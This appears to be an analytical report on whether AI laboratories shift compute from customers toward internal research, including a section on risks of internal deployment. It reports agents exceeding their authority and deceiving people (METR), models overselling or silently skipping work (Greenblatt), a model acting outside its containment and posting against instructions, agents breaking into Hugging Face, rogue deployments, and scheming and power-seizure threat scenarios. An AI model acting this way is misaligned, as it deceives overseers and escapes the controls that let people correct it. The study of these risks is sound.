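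OpenAI's September report also gives an example of a laboratory redirecting research chips when it couldn't use them as planned. On August 7, preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities led OpenAI to require that the model run in more secure research environments. Over the following week, the compute allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning that OpenAI analyzed fell by 59.2%. Compute for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

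These percentages imply that Astra-class models used about a quarter of the compute in question before the restriction. For every 100 chips in use then, Astra-class models went from about 25 chips to 10 and other models from 75 to 87, so the total fell only to about 98.

Researchers also told OpenAI informally that they had found other uses for the compute that the new rules kept them from using on Astra. The company concluded that compute "remains valuable and flexible" under new controls and will be put to other uses within research. This is direct evidence that a laboratory can lose much of the use of its best model without giving its customers more chips. But the evidence covers only one week and part of OpenAI's research, and a company may need longer than that to move chips from research to customers.

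On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training, which gives each job an isolated environment to run in. It then restored the service with significant new restrictions. Reinforcement learning compute fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows, and for two weeks OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. From then until August 6, tests of the new security and safety measures accounted for most of the chips used in Astra-class experiments.

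In July, researchers lost a service that their other models also needed, whereas in August they could switch to another model. A rule that limits work on one model may therefore hardly change how much compute a laboratory uses for research, while a rule that limits the systems all its models share can reduce it quickly.

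## What is lost when a model's main user is its developer

OpenAI's research agents probably still use much less inference than its customers, but they work on the systems that produce its next models. An error in an agent's code could therefore affect everyone who later uses those models. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, similarly describe internal use as "upstream" of external use, because a company's use of its own models today determines what it can sell later, and when.

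### How an internal system may differ

In 2025, Stix and colleagues compared the AI systems that companies sell with those they use themselves. They called the comparison speculative because companies disclosed very little about their internal systems.

Before selling a model, a company often has specialists try to make it misbehave, and once it is on sale, many kinds of users report problems. It was unclear whether any company tested the models it kept for internal use as thoroughly. Staff might learn what a new model can do by using it in their own work, and discover a dangerous fault only when something goes wrong.

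Models used inside a company may also have weaker safeguards. Companies train their commercial models to refuse harmful requests, but their researchers sometimes use a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request. Safeguards often make a model less capable, which gives a company a reason to relax them for its own staff.

An internal model may also have far more access than a customer's chatbot. The chatbot can't run code on the laboratory's servers, whereas a research agent may need to read and change the laboratory's code and use its chips for experiments. Without deliberate limits, an agent might be able to alter its own training or the software that monitors it, although Stix and colleagues had no public evidence of what companies allowed. In their report's summary, they worry most about AI systems becoming the users of other AI systems, because this could create self-reinforcing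 loops that people don't control.

A company that sells an unreliable product damages its reputation and loses customers, but it has less to lose when a model fails for its own staff. Kwon and Casper add that customers need stable versions of a model, while a company can keep changing one that only its staff use. The results of a safety test may therefore soon be out of date.

At least one company has changed its practice since 2025. Anthropic assessed the alignment of Claude Mythos Preview, meaning how well its behavior matched what the company intended, before deploying it internally. But such tests can mislead, because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently outside it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts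 from its main behavioral tests. The institute therefore wants companies to rely more on monitoring models in use.

### Two threat scenarios

The first threat Stix and colleagues describe is loss of control through the research pipeline. It involves a *scheming* model, which pursues goals its developers did not intend and hides this from them. In their example, a company tells an AI system to improve AI research. The system cuts the cost of training to a third, so the company gives it harder work, more resources and more freedom. Ethics reviews and other checks slow the system down. Whenever it achieves more by getting around one, that success reinforces the habit, until the system seeks resources and avoids oversight in whatever it does. By then it may be helping to train its successors, which could acquire the same habits. When the company notices, it may be unable to regain control.

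Rapid progress would leave less time to notice problems. Stix and colleagues start from an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so that training a model to the same level takes a third of the compute a year later. They suppose that AI triples this rate, which they calculate as a ninefold improvement per year. But that would only double the speed of research, because a normal year's threefold improvement would take six months (9^0.5 = 3). If research were three times as fast, efficiency would improve 27-fold in a year, and a normal year's progress would take four months.

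In the second scenario, the models do what their users want, and the danger comes from the users. A company's models speed up its research so much that the models become far more capable than any available outside the company. The company, or a few people in it, could then use them to outcompete ordinary businesses, manipulate public opinion or, at the extreme, overthrow a government. AI systems might do most of the work that a coup has traditionally needed many conspirators to do, so a handful of people could carry one out.

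Outsiders might not anticipate this progress. They can watch companies build data centers, but Stix and colleagues argue that the progress could come almost entirely from better software. A company could also move half its chips from customers to research without changing its data centers.

The table separates the steps that have some evidence from those that rest on argument alone.

| Scenario | Step | Basis |
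|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Laboratories use agents for AI research | Companies' own data |
| | Agents deceive people or exceed their instructions | Recorded incidents |
| | Agents keep running without permission | An outside assessment found it plausible on a small scale |
| | Scheming agents pass their goals to their successors | Argument |
| | The company can't regain control | Argument |
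| Concentration of power | The best model stays inside for months | Past releases |
| | Research accelerates without more chips | Argument, with conflicting estimates |
| | Outsiders fail to notice | Gaps in disclosure |
| | A small group uses the models to seize power | Argument |

Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) sets out three conditions for the first scenario: the system does AI research, is highly capable, and is misaligned and inclined to scheme. The third condition is the least certain. The best evidence on it comes from METR, which examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026.

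According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish hard tasks, or to appear to have finished them. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme measures to gain long-term power. It concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, so these limits may no longer hold.

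Anthropic considers the later steps plausible enough to assess. Its risk report on Mythos Preview covers undermining safety research, hiding code that would help future misaligned models, and tampering with those models' training data. Their inclusion does not mean that Anthropic has observed them.

The weakest step in the second scenario is acceleration without more chips, because Whitfill and Wu's two estimates conflict on whether a shortage of experiments would prevent it.

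The claim that outsiders would fail to notice has better support. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes outside assurance as largely unable to cover the risks of using a model internally before its release. METR's study was an exception, but it depended on the companies' cooperation.

Laws fill part of the gap. As Kwon and Casper explain, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both cover internal use and require quarterly summaries of it. Companies must report incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. But neither law defines key terms such as "extensively" or gives regulators an independent way to verify what companies tell them. The European Union's AI Act seems to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, except those developed and used solely for scientific research. A bill proposed in the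 US Congress in 2025 would have no enforcement mechanism for systems that a company never releases.

### Whether customers supply discipline

Kwon and Casper argue that public scrutiny pushes companies to fix visible problems, and that internal use removes this pressure. An April 2025 update to GPT-4o both supports this argument and shows its limits. The new version, which was in use for only three days, flattered people excessively and supported their delusions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that OpenAI withdrew it after widespread complaints.

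But users had also helped cause the problem. According to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*, OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened earlier safeguards against flattery. A small group of users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI trusted the favorable test results over its testers' doubts.

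Whether customers would expose a fault depends on what it costs them and how easily they can see it.

| Fault | Would customers notice? | Would the laboratory's researchers notice? |
|---|---|---|
| The model often fails or stops early | Yes | Yes |
| It ignores a clear instruction | Usually | Usually |
| It flatters the user | Some would, but others would like it | Perhaps |
| It makes a subtle error in research code | Rarely, since few do such research | Perhaps only when a larger experiment fails |
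| It makes a weak result look strong | Only if they check carefully | Only if they check carefully |

In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt reported in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that Anthropic's models often oversold their work, played down problems or claimed to have finished when they had not. The behavior was worst on large tasks whose results were hard to check. When he gave Claude Opus 4.5 a small research project, it often skipped substantial parts without saying so. When he asked other copies of the model to review such work, they often missed cheating unless he told them what kind to look for.

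Greenblatt thought there was about a 70% chance that these particular problems would be greatly reduced within a year. He was more skeptical that commercial incentives alone would fix the versions that are hardest to measure. Customers will pay as much for work that only looks good if they can't tell the difference.

The reply to the customer argument is that researchers are demanding users. When an agent's faulty code ruins an experiment, it wastes chip time and a day of the researcher's work. Researchers can also read an agent's records closely and change how the company trains it. The median OpenAI researcher uses thousands of dollars' worth of inference a day, so researchers should quickly notice anything that slows them down. For agents that work for days at a time, researchers may be the only people who create the conditions in which a fault appears.

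A laboratory's own researchers are a small group doing similar work. Suppose a fault occurs once in a million tasks. If 2,000 researchers each gave their agents 50 tasks a day, it would occur about once every ten days, and someone would have to recognize a single strange result as a fault. In a public service handling 100 million tasks a day, it would occur 100 times a day, in many different settings. Greenblatt suspects that Anthropic described its models too favorably partly because it relied too much on its own measurements and its staff's experience. An employee of an AI laboratory who sometimes calls current models "pretty aligned" objected in a comment to the mood of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, but not to any of its particular claims.

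Researchers also don't suffer all the consequences when a model fails. An error that makes a new method look better than it is does them no harm until someone discovers it. And the safeguards that keep an agent from harming people outside the company inconvenience researchers every day, while much of the harm those safeguards prevent would fall on outsiders.

### OpenAI's pause of an internal model

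In 2026, OpenAI's staff began limited use of a model that could work on its own for very long periods. The company announced in May that the model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), staff also saw it take actions that nobody had approved, including some outside the computing environment meant to contain it. The tests OpenAI normally ran before deployment had missed this behavior.

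OpenAI stopped internal use of the model and wrote new tests based on the incidents. It trained the model to retain its instructions better during long tasks and added a monitor that follows each whole task and can pause it. When OpenAI reran a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards afterwards.

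This case supports the reply on behalf of researchers. Internal users found a fault that formal tests had missed, and the company stopped using a valuable model until it had responded. Customers might have found the fault sooner, but only by being exposed to it. OpenAI calls its practice of releasing systems and learning from their use "iterative deployment". Fortune (2025) reported that when OpenAI defended this practice in 2025, Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, objected that its account favored releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

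But the public learned of the pause only on July 20, several weeks after OpenAI had begun restoring access. Outsiders had no chance to question the decision to restore access before it was made, and they still depend on the company's judgment of how serious the incidents were. OpenAI has since been adjusting the safeguards to interrupt staff less often, and says it can do this without weakening them. These adjustments would be subject to the pressure that Stix and colleagues expected, because the company that sets the safeguards also benefits when they interrupt its work less.

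Outsiders had seen the result of one incident. The model, which nobody outside OpenAI could use, posted its solution to a public programming contest despite instructions to report only on an internal channel. OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry, but other participants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. One of the six, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, built on the method in OpenAI's entry.

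Internal use can also harm outsiders directly. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test that involved no customers. The following month, OpenAI acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

### Share of compute or access to the best model

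The share of compute used for research is a poor measure of the danger of losing control of AI. That danger depends mostly on which model does the research, what it has permission to change, and whether people can check its work. One capable agent with access to the training code could do serious damage using very few chips. The number of agents affects how well people can supervise them, but even a small share of compute can run a large number. In AI 2027, research agents use only 6% of the company's compute, but there are 600,000 copies. If 2,000 researchers divided the supervision equally, each would be responsible for 300.

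How concentrated power becomes depends mainly on the gap between the best model inside a company and the best one available to everyone else. That gap can be wide even at a company that uses most of its chips for customers, if only a few executives have access to the best model. The company's total compute also matters, because those executives would need many copies of the model to dominate an industry. Using most chips for customers would offer limited protection, because the company could move them to internal use whenever it was willing to lose the revenue.

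A developer gets no customer feedback on its research model if customers use a different one, however it splits its compute. Customers also put pressure on the developer through their spending, which depends more on revenue than on how many chips serve them. In Dean's forecast, customers still pay for all of the leading company's compute in 2027, so the company has a strong reason to fix the models it sells them. But by September they are using Agent-3-mini while Agent-4 does the research, so they can't report faults in Agent-4.

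## Which observations would confirm or refute the shift

AI 2027 predicts that laboratories will turn towards their own research around the arrival of a superhuman coder, which it expects in March 2027. If no company has automated its coding by the end of 2027, an external share of 35% would refute the dates but would not test the reasoning.

The table compares the shift Dean projected with a future in which sales keep growing and customers keep roughly their current share of compute.

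| Indicator | If the shift happens | If customers keep their share | Latest reading | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| External share of compute spending | About 20% in early 2027, 13% by the end of the year | 30% or more throughout 2027 | Anthropic: at most 34% in the first half of 2026; OpenAI: 30% to 50% in 2025 | Weak sales, cheaper serving, errors in the margin |
| Research agents' inference compared with customers' | 30% in early 2027, 46% by the end of the year | Below 15% | OpenAI: 8% to 14% in October 2026, comparing list prices with revenue | Guesses about headcount and revenue |
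| Time between internal use and release of the best model | More than six months, with no safety reason | Three months or less | GPT-6 Astra: released about a month after OpenAI restricted its internal use | Safety holds, unknown starting dates |
| Customer limits and prices | Tighter limits at all hours, while serving costs grow more slowly than the compute bill | Tighter limits at busy hours, while serving costs keep up with the bill | Anthropic cut peak-hour quotas earlier in 2026 and lowered prices in September | Demand that outgrows supply |
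| Capacity rented in or out | Owners take chips back from rivals for their own research | Owners with weaker models keep renting chips out | SpaceXAI is renting more chips to Anthropic | Renting in fits both |
| Growth of revenue and compute | Revenue grows faster | Revenue grows faster | Anthropic's compute costs grew faster in the third quarter of 2026 | Expensive short-term chips |

The percentages for research agents come from dividing their 6% of compute in Dean's table by the customers' share. OpenAI's agents would reach 30% if the median researcher used about $9,000 of inference a day at API prices, up from $2,400 in October. This assumes 2,000 researchers, revenue of $70 billion a year, and the same gap between the median and the mean as in October. If revenue doubled, the $9,000 threshold would double too.

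Claim (d), that research agents use more inference than customers, would require a median of about $30,000 a day on the same assumptions. Claim (d) never comes true in AI 2027, so a median that high in 2027 would contradict Dean's table but support a stronger version of the forecast.

The threshold for release delays is a rougher judgment. OpenAI waited six months to sell GPT-4, even though no model could do much research at the time, so a delay of that length is not a sign of the shift.

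### The external share in 2027

Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so its results for the first quarter of 2027 should appear that spring, and those for the last quarter in early 2028. A fall as large as the 15 percentage points Dean projected between 2026 and the end of 2027 should be visible in these results. A fall of three or four points would prove little, given the possible errors in Anthropic's gross margin. The change within one company is a better test than the level, because OpenAI and Anthropic record their costs differently.

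22V Research (2026), which writes for investors, predicted in September that a larger share of Anthropic's compute would earn money as demand for training frontier models stabilizes. It also expected new chips to produce so many more tokens per watt that Anthropic's margins could grow while the average price of a token fell. An external share above 40% at the end of 2027 would fit this forecast and contradict Dean's.

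Customers' share of computing could also be low because sales are weak. Kahn points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) that Anthropic has to pay for its chips whatever happens, but its customers can leave at any time. The company has about $895 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing, with about $70 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026).

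If Anthropic's revenue stays at the third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter, and it still spends 15 cents on serving paying customers for each dollar they pay, those customers would account for $10.2 billion of a $70 billion compute bill, or 15%. That is close to Dean's 13%, but nobody at the company would have decided to put research first. At the same margin, paying customers' estimated share in the third quarter was 26%. To keep it there, Anthropic would need about $121 billion in revenue over the 12 months.

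Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) suggests that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products may be nearing saturation, which would explain why the company's revenue grew more slowly in the third quarter. Mowshowitz expects growth to recover in the fourth quarter because customers like Opus 5.5.

Usage limits and prices help to distinguish a slump in customer demand from a shift towards research. A company with too few customers would probably loosen its limits and offer discounts, while one that wanted its chips for research would have no reason to do either.

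### Customer limits and prices

Customers learn about new limits and prices as soon as they take effect, often months before the laboratory publishes its accounts. A laboratory can cap subscribers' usage, reduce quotas at busy hours, raise its API prices or offer only smaller models. It might do any of these to free chips for research, or because it has more customers than it can serve.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, a newsletter article that presents its authors' own views, estimates how close the world is to a shortage of AI computing power. The authors imagined running Kimi K2.6, a large open model, on all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025. These chips made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. They used the chips' arithmetic and memory speeds to calculate how long requests would take, then adjusted the results to match 111 real tests of a closely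 related model.

By one estimate, the chips could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second, depending mainly on how much text the model has to read for each request. Agents often work with long documents and large amounts of code, so a chip can serve far fewer of them than ordinary chatbot users.

Demand is harder to measure. The paper estimated that software engineers would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second if everyone who used AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. It also found that the number of tokens processed by Google, and by all providers together, had grown about tenfold in a year. Capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing only 3.4-fold. Capacity to run agents may be growing faster. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* page puts it at 4.6-fold in a year, which is still less than half the growth in tokens.

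If demand grows by a factor of 10 a year and capacity by 3.4, demand gains on capacity by a factor of 2.9 each year. Starting from the logarithmic midpoint of each range, demand would overtake capacity in 2027 or early 2028, about when AI 2027 has laboratories turning towards research. But the ranges are so wide that demand could already be ahead or could take more than four years to catch up. The estimates also come with a warning that the size of the models behind today's demand is unknown.

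The paper predicts that in a shortage, tokens from large models will become more expensive and everyday users will move to smaller ones. Customers would notice much the same thing if a laboratory had turned towards research. For example, a laboratory might have 100 chips, of which customers use 30, exactly as many as they need. A year later it has 340 chips. The table compares two cases. In the first, demand grows tenfold and the laboratory raises the customers' share to half. In the second, demand only keeps pace with capacity and the laboratory cuts their share to 17%.

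| | Customer boom | Turn towards research |
|---|---|---|
| Chips that customers need | 300 | 102 |
| Chips that customers get | 170 | 58 |
| Demand met | 57% | 57% |
| External share | 50% | 17% |
| Growth in customers' chips | 5.7-fold | 1.9-fold |

Customers face equally tight limits in both cases, although the share of compute serving them rises in one and falls in the other. Revenue would distinguish the two cases if customers kept paying the same amount per chip, but they may not. In Dean's figures, the leading company earns about $40,000 per H100e serving customers in 2026 and $78,000 in 2027, so its revenue grows faster than its fleet even as it shifts towards research. The cost of serving customers is a more reliable measure. If limits tighten while that cost grows more slowly than total compute spending, the laboratory is keeping a larger share of its compute for itself.

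By this test, Anthropic's limits in 2026 probably had both causes. Demand rose much faster than the company could add chips. But from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, the cost of serving paying customers grew only 2.3-fold, while the compute bill grew 3.8-fold.

Growth in demand may matter more than the shift. Cutting customers' share from 34% to 13% would leave them with 2.6 times fewer chips than if their share had stayed the same. At Epoch AI's growth rates, demand outgrows capacity by the same factor in about 11 months. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that better chips and software were making computing cheaper, but that usage was growing so quickly that even record investment would not meet all the demand.

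The hours at which usage limits apply are another clue. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic reduced its quotas at peak times and encouraged customers to use Claude at other times. This suggests customers were competing with each other for chips during the day and leaving some free at night. Training runs and research agents can use chips around the clock, so a laboratory that valued research above sales would have little reason to attract customers at night. The clue is imperfect because researchers may also start most of their agents during the working day.

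Prices are harder to interpret because the cost of serving customers keeps changing. In September, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 cut the cost of typical workloads by about 25% compared with Fable 5, on top of a larger cut for tasks on Opus 5.5. Tom's Hardware reports that both cuts came from a combination of lower prices and greater efficiency. Anthropic was still short of chips, and could have kept its old prices and given the chips it saved to research. It made its models more attractive to customers instead, which is modest evidence against a turn towards research that month. Competition may have forced the price cuts, since Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's models had fallen behind OpenAI's over the summer.

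A price increase would also have to be compared with the cost of chips. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% from the start of 2026 to May, and Epoch AI thought that OpenAI's and Anthropic's purchases were the most likely cause. A laboratory that raises its API prices by a similar amount may only be passing on its costs. A laboratory restricting its best model even for customers who pay the full API price would be stronger evidence of the shift, because any company short of chips has reason to first limit free users and heavy subscribers, who usually bring in less money per chip.

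### Rented chips and revenue growth

A laboratory that rents more chips may intend them for customers or for research. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* (2026), Anthropic attributes its need for short-term capacity to customer demand and expects to use more such capacity in the near term. That explanation suggests the chips are for customers, but they join the pool that Anthropic also uses for research.

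A company's decision to rent out chips is more informative. SpaceXAI's agreements with Anthropic are now worth up to $120.5 billion. Payments should reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI delivers all the capacity, which the company expects to do in December 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. From early 2027, SpaceXAI can give notice and take the chips back to develop Grok.

If SpaceXAI canceled the agreements while Anthropic was still willing to pay, that would be strong evidence that it had come to value its own research more than a very large income. If Anthropic canceled, a more likely reason would be weak demand or cheaper chips elsewhere. If the agreements continue through 2027, SpaceXAI presumably still values the rent more than extra work on Grok.

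Dean projected that revenue would grow faster than compute spending, so such growth is not evidence against the shift. In his projection, the leading company earns $1.13 per dollar of compute in 2026 and $1.40 in 2027. Anthropic earned $2.08 per dollar in the second quarter of 2026, up from $0.40 in early 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue grew from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026). Epoch AI expected their computing capacity to grow only about fourfold over the whole year.

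Whether Anthropic's revenue grew faster than its compute costs depends on the period chosen. Third-quarter revenue was 12 times that of a year earlier, while compute costs were about five times as high. Compared with the second quarter, however, revenue grew by 47% and compute costs by about 77%, to $9.9 billion, so revenue per dollar spent on compute fell to about $1.71.

Anthropic's costs rose faster than its capacity because it paid much more than usual for its short-term chips, so that fall is not clear evidence of a turn towards research. Digitec guesses in *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026) that the end of temporary discounts from SpaceX also contributed.

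### How much one observation should change a forecast

Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% chance that a certain laboratory is turning towards research in the way AI 2027 describes. The laboratory then uses its best model internally for nine months without selling it. The forecaster thinks that a laboratory turning towards research would do this with a probability of 60%, and any other laboratory with a probability of 20%. The delay is therefore three times as likely under the shift. Bayes' rule gives the new probability:

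(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.12 / 0.28 ≈ 43%.

Even this fairly strong piece of evidence leaves the shift less likely than not.

If the laboratory had paused the release because it found the model dangerous in testing, the model might have a 90% chance of staying inside the company for nine months, whether or not the company was turning towards research. The delay would then not be evidence of a shift, and the forecaster should stay at 20%.

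Outsiders often can't tell whether a model had a serious fault. If half of all new models have one, and faults are equally common at both kinds of laboratory, the probability of a nine-month delay is 75% under the shift and 55% otherwise. Seeing such a delay should then raise the forecaster's probability of the shift from 20% to only about 25%.

A laboratory that wants to keep a model for research could exaggerate the model's danger to justify withholding it from customers, so it matters whether the laboratory also limits its own use. In September 2026, OpenAI restricted internal work on its most capable models as well as their release. If a laboratory turning towards research is only a third as likely as others to restrict both, this observation would lower a forecaster's probability of such a turn from 20% to about 8%.

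A pause can distort the other indicators too. If a laboratory rents fewer chips while its research is paused, the share of its computing that serves customers will rise even if its priorities haven't changed. Comparing laboratories may not correct for this, because Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. If so, a long pause would affect several companies at once.

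Forecasters also have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. Three independent observations, each three times as likely with the shift as without it, would raise a 20% probability to 87%. But a boom in demand could cause tighter limits, higher prices and more chip rentals, in which case the three together may be little stronger as evidence than one alone.

### Results that would count against the forecast

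Weak research agents would not refute the idea that automation makes laboratories turn towards research, because the automation would not have happened. The strongest evidence against it would come from a leading laboratory whose agents could complete most week-long research tasks without help. OpenAI's agents were far from that in October 2026, when they completed 35% of tasks that take a person four to eight hours. Once a laboratory had reached that level, all of the following would have to hold for a year:

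- Customers keep at least 30% of its compute.
- It sells its best model within three months of first using it internally.
- Its research agents use less than 15% as much inference as its customers.

These results would count as evidence only if no safety pause or government rule had caused them. If the law set a minimum external share, as the AI Futures Project proposed, a high external share would not show what a company preferred.

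If the laboratory was free to choose, its managers would have had a year to see what automated researchers could do and would still have given customers their usual share of the chips. One possible reason is that experiments remained the bottleneck, so extra agents added little. That alone would not explain why the laboratory hadn't moved customers' chips to experiments. Customers must also have been willing to pay enough for the better models to make serving them worth more to the laboratory than research, as Erdil and Barnett's argument about automation implies.

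Claim (a), that all R&D compute exceeds the compute serving customers, could still be true, since the laboratory could use most of the other 70% for research. But the prediction that automation makes the customers' share fall would have failed.
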